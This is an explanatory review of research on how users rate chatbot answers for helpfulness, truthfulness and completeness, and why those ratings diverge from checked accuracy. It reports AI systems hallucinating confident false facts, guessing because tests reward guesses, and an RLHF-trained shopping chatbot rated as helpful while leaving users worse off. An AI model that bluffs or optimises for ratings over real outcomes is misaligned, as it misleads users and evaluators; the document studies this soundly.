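# Why users of language-model assistants rate truthfulness and completeness differently from helpfulness, and how to measure the gap

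## What users judge when they rate a chatbot answer

A language-model assistant, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers questions in fluent prose. The companies that build chatbots and the researchers who study them often ask people to rate the answers. A person can judge whether an answer seems helpful, true or complete, but each judgement rests on different evidence, so someone who can judge one of these well may not be able to judge the others.

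Perceived helpfulness is how well a person says an answer serves their need. Studies also call it usefulness, utility or satisfaction. Perceived truthfulness is how accurate a person believes the answer to be, and perceived completeness is how fully they believe it covers what they need to know. Their counterparts, checked accuracy and checked completeness, are the answer's accuracy and coverage as measured by a competent check against evidence. Helpfulness has no equally clear counterpart, because the person with the need is the main authority on it. The closest is the outcome after the person acted on the answer.

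Small changes in wording can change which of these qualities a question measures. In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a single chatbot exchange (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). To measure perceived truthfulness, they asked, "How accurate or inaccurate do you think the response from this AI chatbot is?" They also asked whether the chatbot provided sufficient information to help the participant evaluate the answer's accuracy. Without the part about evaluating accuracy, this would sound like a question about completeness, but an answer with good sources and a serious omission could score well on the full question.

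### The museum that closes on Mondays

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the museum in a nearby town opened and how to visit it. According to the reply, the museum opened in 1902, is a ten-minute walk from the station, charges eight euros for admission and is open from ten to five. The museum actually opened in 1911, and the reply leaves out that it closes on Mondays. Everything else is right. The user rates the reply five out of five for helpfulness, truthfulness and completeness, then takes the train there the following Monday and finds the museum closed.

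The user was not careless in giving these marks, since they had only the question, the reply and what they already knew to go on. They had asked two things and received a clear response to both, and nothing in the text showed that the year was wrong and the ticket price was correct.

The wrong year is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement by a language model that reads as if it were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who saw only one reply would have seen an ordinary date, with no sign that another attempt would produce a different one. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, and much the same is true of the founding year of a small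 museum. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models make the problem worse, because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Under that scoring a guess can only help, and the guess tends to be a precise date where a vague one would be more honest.

### What a reader can know

The user in the example knows their own need better than anyone. They can tell whether the reply addressed their question, whether they understood it and whether it gave them a plan. But their helpfulness rating was partly a prediction that the plan would work, because they had not yet tried it on the locked door.

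Checking whether an answer is true usually requires evidence from outside it, such as the museum's website, a local history, or a person who knows. Sometimes the reader already knows enough to spot an error. One of the exchanges that Warren and colleagues showed to participants concerned the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons. The incorrect version multiplied the two numbers instead of dividing them, and gave 8 instead of 2. A reader who remembers Newton's second law can catch that without looking anything up. In another exchange, the incorrect version gave the starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. To catch that error, a reader must know the drug or look it up. Most questions people ask a chatbot are probably closer to the labetalol case, since a person who knows the answer has less reason to ask. Users often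 miss errors. Across all the topics in this experiment, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and incorrect ones at 3.63.

Judging completeness also requires the user to know what is missing. A suspicious reader can look up a false year because it appears in the reply, but nothing in the reply shows that it omits the Monday closure. To notice the omission, the user would have to expect directions to a museum to include closing days, as a frequent museum visitor might. Incomplete and false replies can also differ only slightly in wording. If the reply had given the hours as "daily from ten to five", the Monday closure would have made it false as well as incomplete.

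*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a real case similar to the museum example, in which evaluators asked several chatbots about refunds from a bus company. One chatbot gave a long reply with vague information about reimbursement, and every evaluator was satisfied with it. Another cited passengers' rights on trains and gave references to other companies, but only one evaluator found that reply confusing. There were too few evaluators to show how common this is, but unlike ordinary users, they were there specifically to judge the answers.

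### Two gaps

The gap between ratings is easy to confuse with the gap between rating and fact. The first is the difference between two judgements of the same answer, such as how helpful and how truthful it is. The second is the difference between a judgement of one quality, such as truthfulness, and the value found by checking the answer.

Suppose that a checker with access to the museum's records gives the reply 3 out of 5 for accuracy, because one of the two things the user asked for is wrong and the rest is right. Four invented readers then rate the reply:

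| Reader | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Checked accuracy | Gap between ratings | Gap between rating and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A local historian who knows the opening year and wanted only the ticket price | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A visitor with a vague distrust of dates from chatbots | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A teacher who looked up the year and needed it as much as the directions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

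The user in the example shows no gap between ratings but rates truthfulness two points too high. If the checker gives the reply 2 for coverage, the user's 5 for completeness is three points too high. The historian's ratings show a wide gap without any mistake, because an answer can contain an error and still serve a person's purpose if the error doesn't affect that purpose. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show whether a user has judged an answer correctly.

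Users also tend not to revise the ratings they give at the end of a conversation. The user on the museum steps is unlikely to reopen the chat and lower the marks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025, likewise notes that people who act on a chatbot's guidance in more serious matters and regret it may never return to the conversation to say so.

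### Forms of rating and kinds of rater

The museum user rated each quality on a five-point scale. Chat products more often offer a thumbs up or thumbs down, which takes a second but doesn't record which quality the user had in mind. Others ask the rater to choose between two answers to the same question, which shows which one the rater prefers but not whether either is good. If both answers wrongly say the museum opened in 1902, raters' choices between them won't reveal the error.

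Some rating forms combine these judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA collection of over 40,000 compared pairs of answers. Under its guidelines, raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on several axes, tick boxes for particular faults, and then choose the better answer and state by how much. One axis covers both correctness and completeness, so a careful rater of the museum reply would tick "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing", then combine both faults in a single score. *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, already defined correctness to include covering everything in the instruction. In the 2025 guidelines, the helpfulness score is an overall mark that takes account of all the other axes, so it differs from a user's report that an answer met their need. These scores alone therefore can't be used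 to cleanly measure the gap between helpfulness, truthfulness and completeness.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Users rate answers to their own questions. Crowdworkers, who are recruited online and paid to rate answers, judge answers to other people's questions and usually have no expertise in the subject. They have to guess what the user needed, and cannot know that the person who asked about the museum is free only on Mondays. But they may have the time and instructions to check whether an answer is true. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the internet for evidence and forbade them to use language-model tools. They drew on more than 6,400 people, and required relevant degrees for scientific questions and work experience in software engineering for programming questions. Such experts know more about whether an answer is true and what it should contain, but they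 still have to guess what the original user wanted.

Developers use these ratings to train models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This process does not penalize faults that raters cannot see, so when a user gives full marks to an answer that omits the Monday closing, the rating does not train the assistant to include it.

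In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this can affect helpfulness. They recruited 200 people to shop in a simulated online store. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. The chatbot was one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. One version was trained on judgements made straight after a conversation, the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a larger language model made the judgements in place of humans.

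Participants rated the two versions almost equally, giving 3.74 to the version trained on immediate judgements and 3.69 to the version trained with hindsight. Liang and colleagues also scored each participant's outcome. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The average score was −0.16 for the version trained on immediate judgements and 0.43 for the hindsight version. When participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, their mean rating of the first version fell to 2.65, while their rating of the hindsight version stayed at about 3.7. The store was artificial and the chatbot's replies were prepared in advance, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use. But the result shows that people can initially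 rate two assistants as equally helpful even when one leaves them worse off.

### Correctness at a Dutch help desk

Support staff at AFAS, a Dutch maker of business software, were already drawing a distinction like the one researchers make between truthfulness, completeness and helpfulness. Its 70-person support team received almost 112,000 queries in 2023, and AFAS built a chatbot to help them. The chatbot retrieves relevant help documents, a language model writes a reply from them, and an employee checks the reply before it goes to a customer.

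In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) studied what the employees were checking for. They examined about 500 replies that staff had accepted or rejected, with a short reason for each rejection, and Lassche spent a working day beside an employee with twelve years' experience. The common faults were untrue statements, a poor fit with the question or the customer's situation, and missing necessary parts. The researchers therefore defined correctness as truthfulness, relatedness and completeness. For ordinary users, relatedness is mostly part of helpfulness, because they can usually see whether a reply is about their problem.

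The team then gave employees a five-point scale for truthfulness alone, from "very untrue" to "very true". Of the 233 replies in the two sets they collected, 177 received either a 1 or a 5. These experts seem to have treated truth as close to a yes-or-no matter, although they chose which replies to rate, so clear cases may be over-represented. Lassche and colleagues also found that relatedness and completeness affected the truth ratings, and that some true replies received three stars or fewer because the employee knew of a better solution. If experienced staff with a dedicated scale did not fully separate truth from other qualities, members of the public with a thumbs-up button are unlikely to.

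The AFAS work also shows why checking for hallucinations cannot replace checking for accuracy. Some researchers count any statement unsupported by the model's source material as a hallucination, even if it is true. For example, a model might correctly infer from the name of a "salary" button that it opens a salary overview, though no help document says so. A reply can also be faithful to the documents but incorrect because it leaves out something important.

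Lassche and colleagues focused on truthfulness when they tried to automate the checking. They reasoned that an untrue reply can harm the customer and the company, whereas a customer who gets an incomplete reply can ask a follow-up question. This is fair when the customer can tell that something is missing, but the museum user had no reason to ask about Mondays. Even AFAS's own experts found some faults hard to detect, including replies that overlooked a better solution and solutions with undesirable side effects.

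## How truth, completeness and style enter a helpfulness rating

A user's rating of four out of five for a chatbot reply's helpfulness can reflect whether they believed the reply, how much it covered and its tone, but the single number doesn't separate these influences. Researchers can ask people what matters to them, but their answers don't always match the ratings they give. The usual alternative is to collect many ratings and use regression to estimate the weight of each quality.

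Suppose that a few hundred people rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truth, completeness and style. A regression finds the weights that bring this sum as close as possible to the helpfulness ratings:

helpfulness ≈ a + b₁ × truth + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × style

Suppose the best fit is a = 0.5, b₁ = 0.2, b₂ = 0.3 and b₃ = 0.4. If a user gives the museum reply full marks on every quality, the predicted helpfulness rating is 5. If the same user had known that the opening year was wrong and lowered the truth rating to 3, the prediction would have been 4.6. The weight b₁ means that a one-point difference in the truth rating is associated with a 0.2-point difference in helpfulness when the completeness and style ratings stay the same.

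Regression can separate the effects of these qualities only if their ratings sometimes differ. If every reply had the same rating for truth as for completeness, weights of 0.2 and 0.3 would fit as well as weights of 0.5 and 0, and nobody could tell which pair was right. The plain sum also assumes that an extra point for truth raises the helpfulness rating by the same amount in every reply, though adding an interaction term can relax that assumption.

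Even a well-estimated weight doesn't show the direction of causation. Readers may find a reply more helpful because they believe it, or believe it more readily because it pleased them, and both effects produce the same weight. The weight of perceived truth also doesn't show how much actual truth matters. If no reader notices the wrong opening year, the truth ratings stay high and the regression shows no penalty for the error.

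### Refusals weighed more than false statements

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used regression to find which faults lower people's opinion of a text. The 900 texts they studied were news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. Four language models available in 2023 wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest.

One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error and marked each as present or absent:

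- harmful content
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of what the request said
- self-contradiction
- irrelevant material
- refusal of a reasonable request
- repetition
- wrong format or length
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's limits, for example by offering to make a phone call

The list has no entry for an answer that only leaves something out, so this analysis covers incompleteness mainly in its extreme form, a refusal.

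Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to give the same texts an overall mark from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important and imagining how happy they would be with each text if they had sent the request. This mark is close to a measure of perceived helpfulness. These raters did not see the list of errors, so it could not draw their attention to faults they would otherwise have overlooked.

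The researchers then fitted a lasso, a form of regression that gives a type of error zero weight unless it adds enough to the prediction. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result is little evidence of how much people mind them. For instance, hardly any of the texts were harmful, so there was almost no data for estimating the effect of harm.

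Factual errors are harder to notice than refusals, so helpfulness ratings may understate how much people care about truth compared with getting an answer at all. Anyone can see a refusal, but readers have to know the facts or look them up to spot an error. Crowdworkers who searched for errors were told to use Wikipedia or Google, yet they still agreed with one another least about factual errors. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. In a follow-up experiment on assertive wording, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4% of the ordinary answers, while the researchers marked them in 20%.

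Unreliable marking of factual errors tends to make their estimated weight in the overall score too small. If half of the texts marked as false were actually true, the average score for the "false" group would include those true texts, and the difference between the two groups would look smaller than it is. The raters who gave overall scores presumably missed many errors as well. The low weight of factual errors therefore reflects some mixture of raters not caring about errors, raters not noticing them, and unreliable marking, and the data can't separate these causes.

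### A true answer to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to showing cause. They sometimes showed crowdworkers a request with two answers, one of which the same model had written for a different request. For example, the museum user might receive a correct recipe for pea soup. Such an answer deserves a low mark for relevance, but pairing it with the wrong request doesn't make it less true.

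The crowdworkers had clear instructions to judge whether an answer was factually incorrect regardless of the request, and to accept correct but irrelevant information as factual. They followed the instructions in several of their marks, rating the mismatched answers lower for relevance and consistency with the request, and about the same for repetition, refusal and formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, although neither depends on the request.

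This is evidence of a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of an answer and then expect a bad answer to contain more errors. Despite the instructions, some raters may instead have read "factually incorrect" as "not the correct answer to this question", so that their ratings also partly measured something other than truth.

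The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* also conflated their criteria, and relevance and coverage affected the truth ratings of experienced support staff at AFAS. The problem is therefore not limited to hurried crowdworkers. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' test were also attentive as a group, since they rated the mismatched answer below the other one more than 97% of the time.

The halo effect also complicates the regression on the 900 texts. Using separate groups prevents one person's mood or generosity from affecting both sets of marks, but an answer can still make a poor impression on both groups. If the error markers tick "factually incorrect" and the other raters give a low score because of that impression, the regression weight for factual errors will be too large. Unnoticed errors and unreliable marks would make it too small. These data don't show which distortion is greater.

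### What caregivers valued before and after reading

Huang (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, compared what people said they wanted with what predicted their satisfaction. The participants were 191 people in the United States, each the main caregiver of at least one child. GPT-4o answered 40 questions about common childhood infections, each in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each participant evaluated two answers to each of three questions, for a total of 1,146 evaluations.

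Before reading any answers, the caregivers rated the importance of eight qualities, and could place no more than three at the same level. Over 80% gave accuracy and credibility high or very high importance. After reading each answer, they rated it from 1 to 5 on the same eight qualities and on overall satisfaction. Huang then fitted a regression designed for ratings that accounted for some people giving higher marks than others and some questions attracting higher marks.

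The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Usefulness had an odds ratio of 2.53, so when the other seven ratings stayed the same, one more point for usefulness was associated with 2.53 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. If the chance of a higher rating was 50% without the extra point, it would be 72% with it. The last column shows the same conversion for each quality.

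| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Odds ratio (95% interval) | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 72% |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 68% |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 64% |
| Readability and style | Among the lowest | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 64% |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 60% |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 60% |
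| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 59% |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) | 51% |

In the survey, accuracy means "perceived correctness". Huang deliberately left out qualities that only a medical expert could judge, and did not compare the caregivers' ratings with a medical check of the answers. The figure of 1.81 therefore describes how satisfaction rose with the belief that an answer was correct, and a wrong answer that caregivers believed would have raised satisfaction as much as a right one.

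The regression's design makes accuracy's low rank less surprising. Usefulness and satisfaction are both forms of perceived helpfulness, so the regression partly predicts helpfulness from itself. A parent may find an answer useful because it seems correct. When the regression holds usefulness constant, that part of accuracy's influence is counted under usefulness, and 1.81 measures only what remains. The intervals for accuracy and usefulness also overlap, so their order is less certain than the two figures suggest.

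Caregivers may have judged their own priorities correctly despite this result. A traveller who cares more about safety than price may choose between flights by price because they all seem safe. Similarly, caregivers may have found nearly all of GPT-4o's answers accurate enough, so that other qualities accounted for most of the differences in satisfaction. The answers' average accuracy rating was above 4 out of 5, and caregivers agreed more closely about accuracy than about any other quality.

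### Coverage without credit

Comprehensiveness had almost no relation to satisfaction after the regression controlled for the other seven ratings. Huang defined comprehensiveness as the breadth of aspects an answer covers, and thoroughness as its level of detail and depth. Both are part of perceived completeness, but thoroughness was the second-best predictor of satisfaction and comprehensiveness was the worst.

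Huang offers two possible reasons. People who found an answer detailed probably also found it broad, so the thoroughness ratings may already have captured the effect of comprehensiveness. Or caregivers may have associated comprehensive answers with excessive length. Their comments give some support to the second reason, since 120 of the 415 negative comments were about answers that were too long or slow to reach the point.

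The overlap seems the more likely reason, though, because the caregivers rated how satisfied they were with each quality, not how much of it they saw. Someone who found an answer too broad could give it a low mark for comprehensiveness, which would then go together with low satisfaction. Huang tested for overlap with the variance inflation factor, and every quality stayed below the usual limit of 5. But a factor of 5 means that the other ratings predict 80% of the variation in a quality's rating, so two ratings can pass this test and still overlap a great deal.

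Missing information did matter to the caregivers. In 116 negative comments they complained of too little detail, almost as often as they complained of length. Huang looked more closely and found that they often wanted something specific: what to do next, which symptoms to watch for, when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the advice made sense. An answer that lacked these things could be rated lower for usefulness or credibility but not for comprehensiveness. Completeness can therefore influence a helpfulness rating even when the comprehensiveness rating has no weight.

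The same caution applies to style. Readability and style had nearly the same odds ratio as accuracy, although caregivers had put them among the least important qualities. Higher empathy ratings also went with higher satisfaction, but caregivers disagreed sharply about empathy itself. Some found warm language comforting, while 18 rejected any show of empathy from a chatbot. One of these 18 trusted the content less because of its tone, writing that it "makes me distrust the information". Participants were rating their satisfaction with an answer's warmth, so someone who wanted no sympathy could give a cool, factual reply a 5 for empathy. The positive odds ratio therefore doesn't mean that warmer replies pleased people more.

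### Why correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide in HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets seem to contradict both of these studies. In *HelpSteer*, ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlation was 0.94 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which used newer models.

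The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one rating that a straight line can predict from the other. For correctness and helpfulness in the first dataset, this share is 72.7%. *HelpSteer* also reports a regression that predicts helpfulness from correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together, which explains 73.0% of the variation. Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore add only about 0.3 percentage points to what correctness explains alone. Coherence by itself has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, but it adds almost nothing to the prediction once correctness is included.

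Wang and colleagues attribute the higher correlation between factual accuracy and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 to better models. Nearly all the replies were now coherent, with an average coherence rating of 3.64 on a scale from 0 to 4, so factual accuracy had more influence on which reply seemed helpful. Coherence's own correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which fits this explanation because a quality that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness. But the requests had also changed, from largely business tasks such as summarizing a supplied text to mostly requests that ChatGPT users had shared. The way the ratings were made could also explain some of the increase.

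The roughly 200 annotators of the first HelpSteer dataset took a course and then a test in which they rated 35 sample replies. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three rating each reply, and instructed them to search the internet when they were unsure whether a reply was correct. The people who gave overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment had no such instruction. Annotators who look things up should notice more false statements, and a statement can lower a helpfulness rating for being false only if the annotator thinks it is false. Truth would then have a real effect on helpfulness ratings, but that effect depends on checking, and most chatbot users probably check less.

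Quality control also affected which ratings were kept. Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of the samples because annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, and excluded about half of all annotations overall. This reduced careless marking, but it may also have removed replies that suited one reader but not another, including some with the widest gaps between helpfulness and correctness.

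Each HelpSteer annotator rated both the correctness and the helpfulness of a reply. Data from Hosking and colleagues show how having one person do both can affect the ratings. They collected overall scores from crowdworkers who had searched for errors and from others who had never seen the list of error types. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores correlated more strongly with the errors.

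A list of faults can change how raters rank two models, as the averages for Falcon 40B and MPT 30B show. Crowdworkers found that Falcon misrepresented the request in 8.1% of its answers and strayed from the topic in 6.9%, against 3.1% and 2.2% for MPT. Raters who gave only overall scores put Falcon slightly ahead, by 3.79 to 3.76, while those who had first searched for errors put MPT ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66. The differences are small, and it is unclear from this comparison whether the list itself or the act of giving both ratings had more influence.

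HelpSteer2 contains a further hint that ratings of correctness and helpfulness share more than the quality of the reply. After filtering, agreement between two annotators was about 0.79 for each rating. An average of three annotators' marks is more reliable than a single mark, and a standard formula puts its reliability at 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79), or about 0.92. Two separate panels of three rating the same quality would therefore produce averages with a correlation of about 0.92. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness, supposedly different qualities, was 0.94. One explanation is that the same annotators gave both ratings, so someone who was too generous on one was too generous on the other. The calculation is suggestive at most, because the margin is narrow and the measure of agreement isn't quite the kind that the formula requires.

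This can't be the whole explanation, because Huang's caregivers also gave all their ratings themselves, and accuracy didn't dominate their satisfaction. The two results also use different statistics. The correlation of 0.94 doesn't account for any other quality, while the odds ratio of 1.81 measures the association between accuracy and satisfaction after adjusting for seven other ratings. A simple correlation between perceived accuracy and satisfaction might have been high among the caregivers too.

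The most convincing explanation is that correctness in NVIDIA's HelpSteer includes completeness and even relevance. A reply that attempts the wrong task or is irrelevant to the request scores 0. Hosking and colleagues, by contrast, told their crowdworkers to count a true statement as factual even if it was irrelevant. A correct soup recipe given in reply to a question about a museum should therefore get full marks for factuality from their raters but a 0 for correctness in HelpSteer.

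The annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer* include an example in which the user asked for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the reply just copied the passage's first sentence. Everything in the reply came from the passage, but the guidelines rated it 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it had failed to do the task. An annotator who followed this example would give such a reply low ratings for both without finding any false statement.

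The helpfulness score is also an overall mark, so the correlation of 0.94 is between overall quality and a combination of truth, coverage and instruction-following. Truth alone could still have only a modest weight in the helpfulness score.

### Not all errors cost the same

The HelpSteer project also asked annotators which of two replies they preferred, and by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that this preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. Such a preference score mostly repeats the helpfulness judgement, but it can capture smaller differences. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

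The guidelines for these comparisons put following instructions first, correctness second, formatting third and clarity fourth. An annotator who preferred a reply that did what the user asked over a more accurate one may therefore have been following the guidelines as much as their own taste. Hosking and colleagues let the crowdworkers who gave overall ratings decide for themselves what mattered, and refusal, the plainest failure to follow an instruction, still had the largest weight. Those ratings agree with the guidelines' ranking, but only the ratings are evidence of what people prefer without being told.

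In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave annotators an example of how to weigh errors. A user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One reply correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Under the guidelines, the first reply is better, even though it has two errors and the second has only one, because the user asked for the winner.

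Most users would probably agree that some factual errors matter more than others, which is a problem for any regression that gives all errors a single weight. That weight is an average over mistakes that ruin an answer and mistakes that hardly affect it. A museum visitor who is told the wrong founding year can still visit as planned, but one who is told the wrong closing day may find the museum shut. If a collection of answers had many errors of the first kind, the regression would give truth a small weight even if every reader noticed every error. Many errors of the second kind would make the weight large. The weight therefore depends on which answers were rated as well as on who rated them.

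Even when correctness and helpfulness ratings nearly coincide, the remaining difference can matter for training. *HelpSteer* compared versions of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, trained on all the ratings or with one kind left out. Leaving out the helpfulness ratings raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.575, but lowered its score on a helpfulness test judged by GPT-4 from 7.54 to 7.17 out of 10. Leaving out the correctness ratings lowered both scores. These small differences between single versions of a 2023 model are weak evidence, but they suggest that training on helpfulness ratings can make a model slightly less accurate, even when annotators count correctness as part of helpfulness.

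### The gap can run in either direction

People can give truth a small weight when rating helpfulness without rating answers as more helpful than true on average. Mean correctness was slightly higher than mean helpfulness in both HelpSteer (2.84 versus 2.79 out of 4) and HelpSteer2 (2.96 versus 2.87). Among Huang's caregivers, average ratings for accuracy and usefulness were within about a tenth of a point of each other.

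Even with averages this close, the helpfulness and correctness ratings can differ on individual answers, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The published correlations and spreads imply that the difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.54 points in HelpSteer and 0.43 in HelpSteer2. Differences of about half a point were therefore common, although the average difference was a tenth of a point or less.

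Physics students who rated feedback from a language model showed a much larger gap, giving it an average of 4.4 for correctness and only 3.6 for usefulness. Feedback can be correct without helping a student with the next problem. The students also gave similar correctness ratings to right and wrong feedback, so they may have missed the errors. The 27 right and 9 wrong cases are too few to establish that students rated them equally, but the similar ratings suggest caution in treating the 4.4 average as a sign that the feedback was sound.

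In a 2022 experiment, people who solved crossword puzzles with the help of language models found one model more helpful than others, even on a puzzle where its help made their solutions less accurate.

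## How often users notice false statements in fluent answers

The museum user did not notice that the opening year was wrong. How often readers miss such errors depends on the error, what they know, and whether they have the time and means to check. Experiments with different errors and readers therefore give very different figures.

The usual measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. If 100 people read the museum reply and 70 of them call it accurate, the rate is 70%. Studies also need to measure the share of correct answers that people reject, because a reader who distrusted everything a chatbot wrote would have a false acceptance rate of zero but would reject every true answer.

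To test how often users notice false statements, researchers can insert false statements into answers themselves, so they know in advance that those statements are false. They can then show the same answer with and without the error, but an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models usually make. Researchers can also collect errors that a model made by itself. These are more realistic, but someone has to decide which answers are wrong and may be mistaken.

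### Planted errors

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 (September 2023 version) answer 54 general questions and checked the answers by hand. They then had the model write two false versions of each answer, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious one. For example, where a correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version changed it to a pale violet hue, and the obvious version changed it to neon green and called it a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

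In January 2024, 419 American adults from an online recruitment site each read 18 answers: six genuine, six with minor errors and six with major ones. After having the chance to like, dislike or share each answer, they rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning "unsure". Nahar and colleagues counted a genuine answer as correctly judged if it got a 4 or 5, and a false one if it got a 1 or 2.

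| Version of the answer | Mean accuracy rating | Correctly judged | Liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.99 | 72% | 71% |
| Minor error | 3.21 | 29% | 52% |
| Major error | 2.43 | 53% | 34% |

The procedure section includes no rule about looking things up. Participants spent about 13 minutes on the 18 answers, or about 43 seconds on each, which left little time to do so.

Nahar and colleagues describe error detection as near or below chance. They put chance at 40%, because two of the five points on the scale count as correct for a false answer. That figure assumes readers pick points at random, but a reader who has no idea can pick "unsure". The average ratings are a fairer measure. Genuine answers scored almost 0.8 points higher than answers with minor errors, so participants did respond to the errors, even though they seldom rejected those answers outright.

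Some of the minor errors may also have been less clear-cut than the violet hue. To confirm that the altered answers were false, the researchers had two language models check that these answers did not imply the genuine one. A vague answer, or one that adds an unrelated claim, can pass that check without contradicting anything.

About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information. They correctly judged 32% of minor errors and 57% of major errors, compared with 25% and 48% in the group without the warning. Both groups rated genuine answers practically the same, so the warning didn't simply make people distrust every answer. But it had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared answers. A developer who treated likes as a sign of quality would have counted about half of the answers with minor errors as good, with or without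 the warning.

The gap of 0.8 points is much wider than the 0.15 points that Warren and colleagues found between correct and incorrect answers. Each of Warren's participants saw a single exchange, whereas Nahar's participants saw 18 answers in a row, two-thirds of them false and some absurd, which probably made them more suspicious. GPT-3.5 had also been instructed to make things up, and it added words such as "surprisingly" that may have helped participants recognize the false answers.

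Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors that readers should have found even easier to spot. GPT-4 wrote several versions of its answers to 40 general questions: correct, with minor factual errors, with major factual errors, and with spelling or grammar mistakes. Each version was written at about 100 words and at about 50. In one answer about coping with stress, the minor errors included an invented meditation professional called John Zen. A version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

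The raters were 377 American crowdworkers, who compared two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The description of the task includes no rule about looking things up. Wu and Aji conclude from the results that the crowdworkers did little fact-checking.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. Every version starts at 1,000 and gains points when it beats another. If one version's score is d points above another's, its expected share of wins, with a tie counted as half a win, is:

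expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two answers with equal Elo scores are each expected to win 50% of comparisons, and an answer with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%. When crowdworkers judged accuracy separately, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955. With an 8-point lead, the correct answers would be expected to win only 51% of comparisons, so the crowdworkers showed almost no preference for them.

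When crowdworkers gave a single overall verdict, long correct answers had an Elo rating of 1,091 and long answers with major factual errors had 1,025, so the correct answer would be expected to win 59% of direct comparisons. Long answers with correct facts but bad grammar were rated 1,015, slightly below those with major factual errors.

Twenty better-educated raters, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, did much better on a sample of 200 pairs. Their accuracy judgments gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 1,040 and short answers with major errors 787, which corresponds to an expected share of 81% for the correct answers. The raters were not specialists in the topics, and the questions didn't require specialist knowledge. They spent about two minutes on each pair, so care may be as good an explanation for their results as knowledge.

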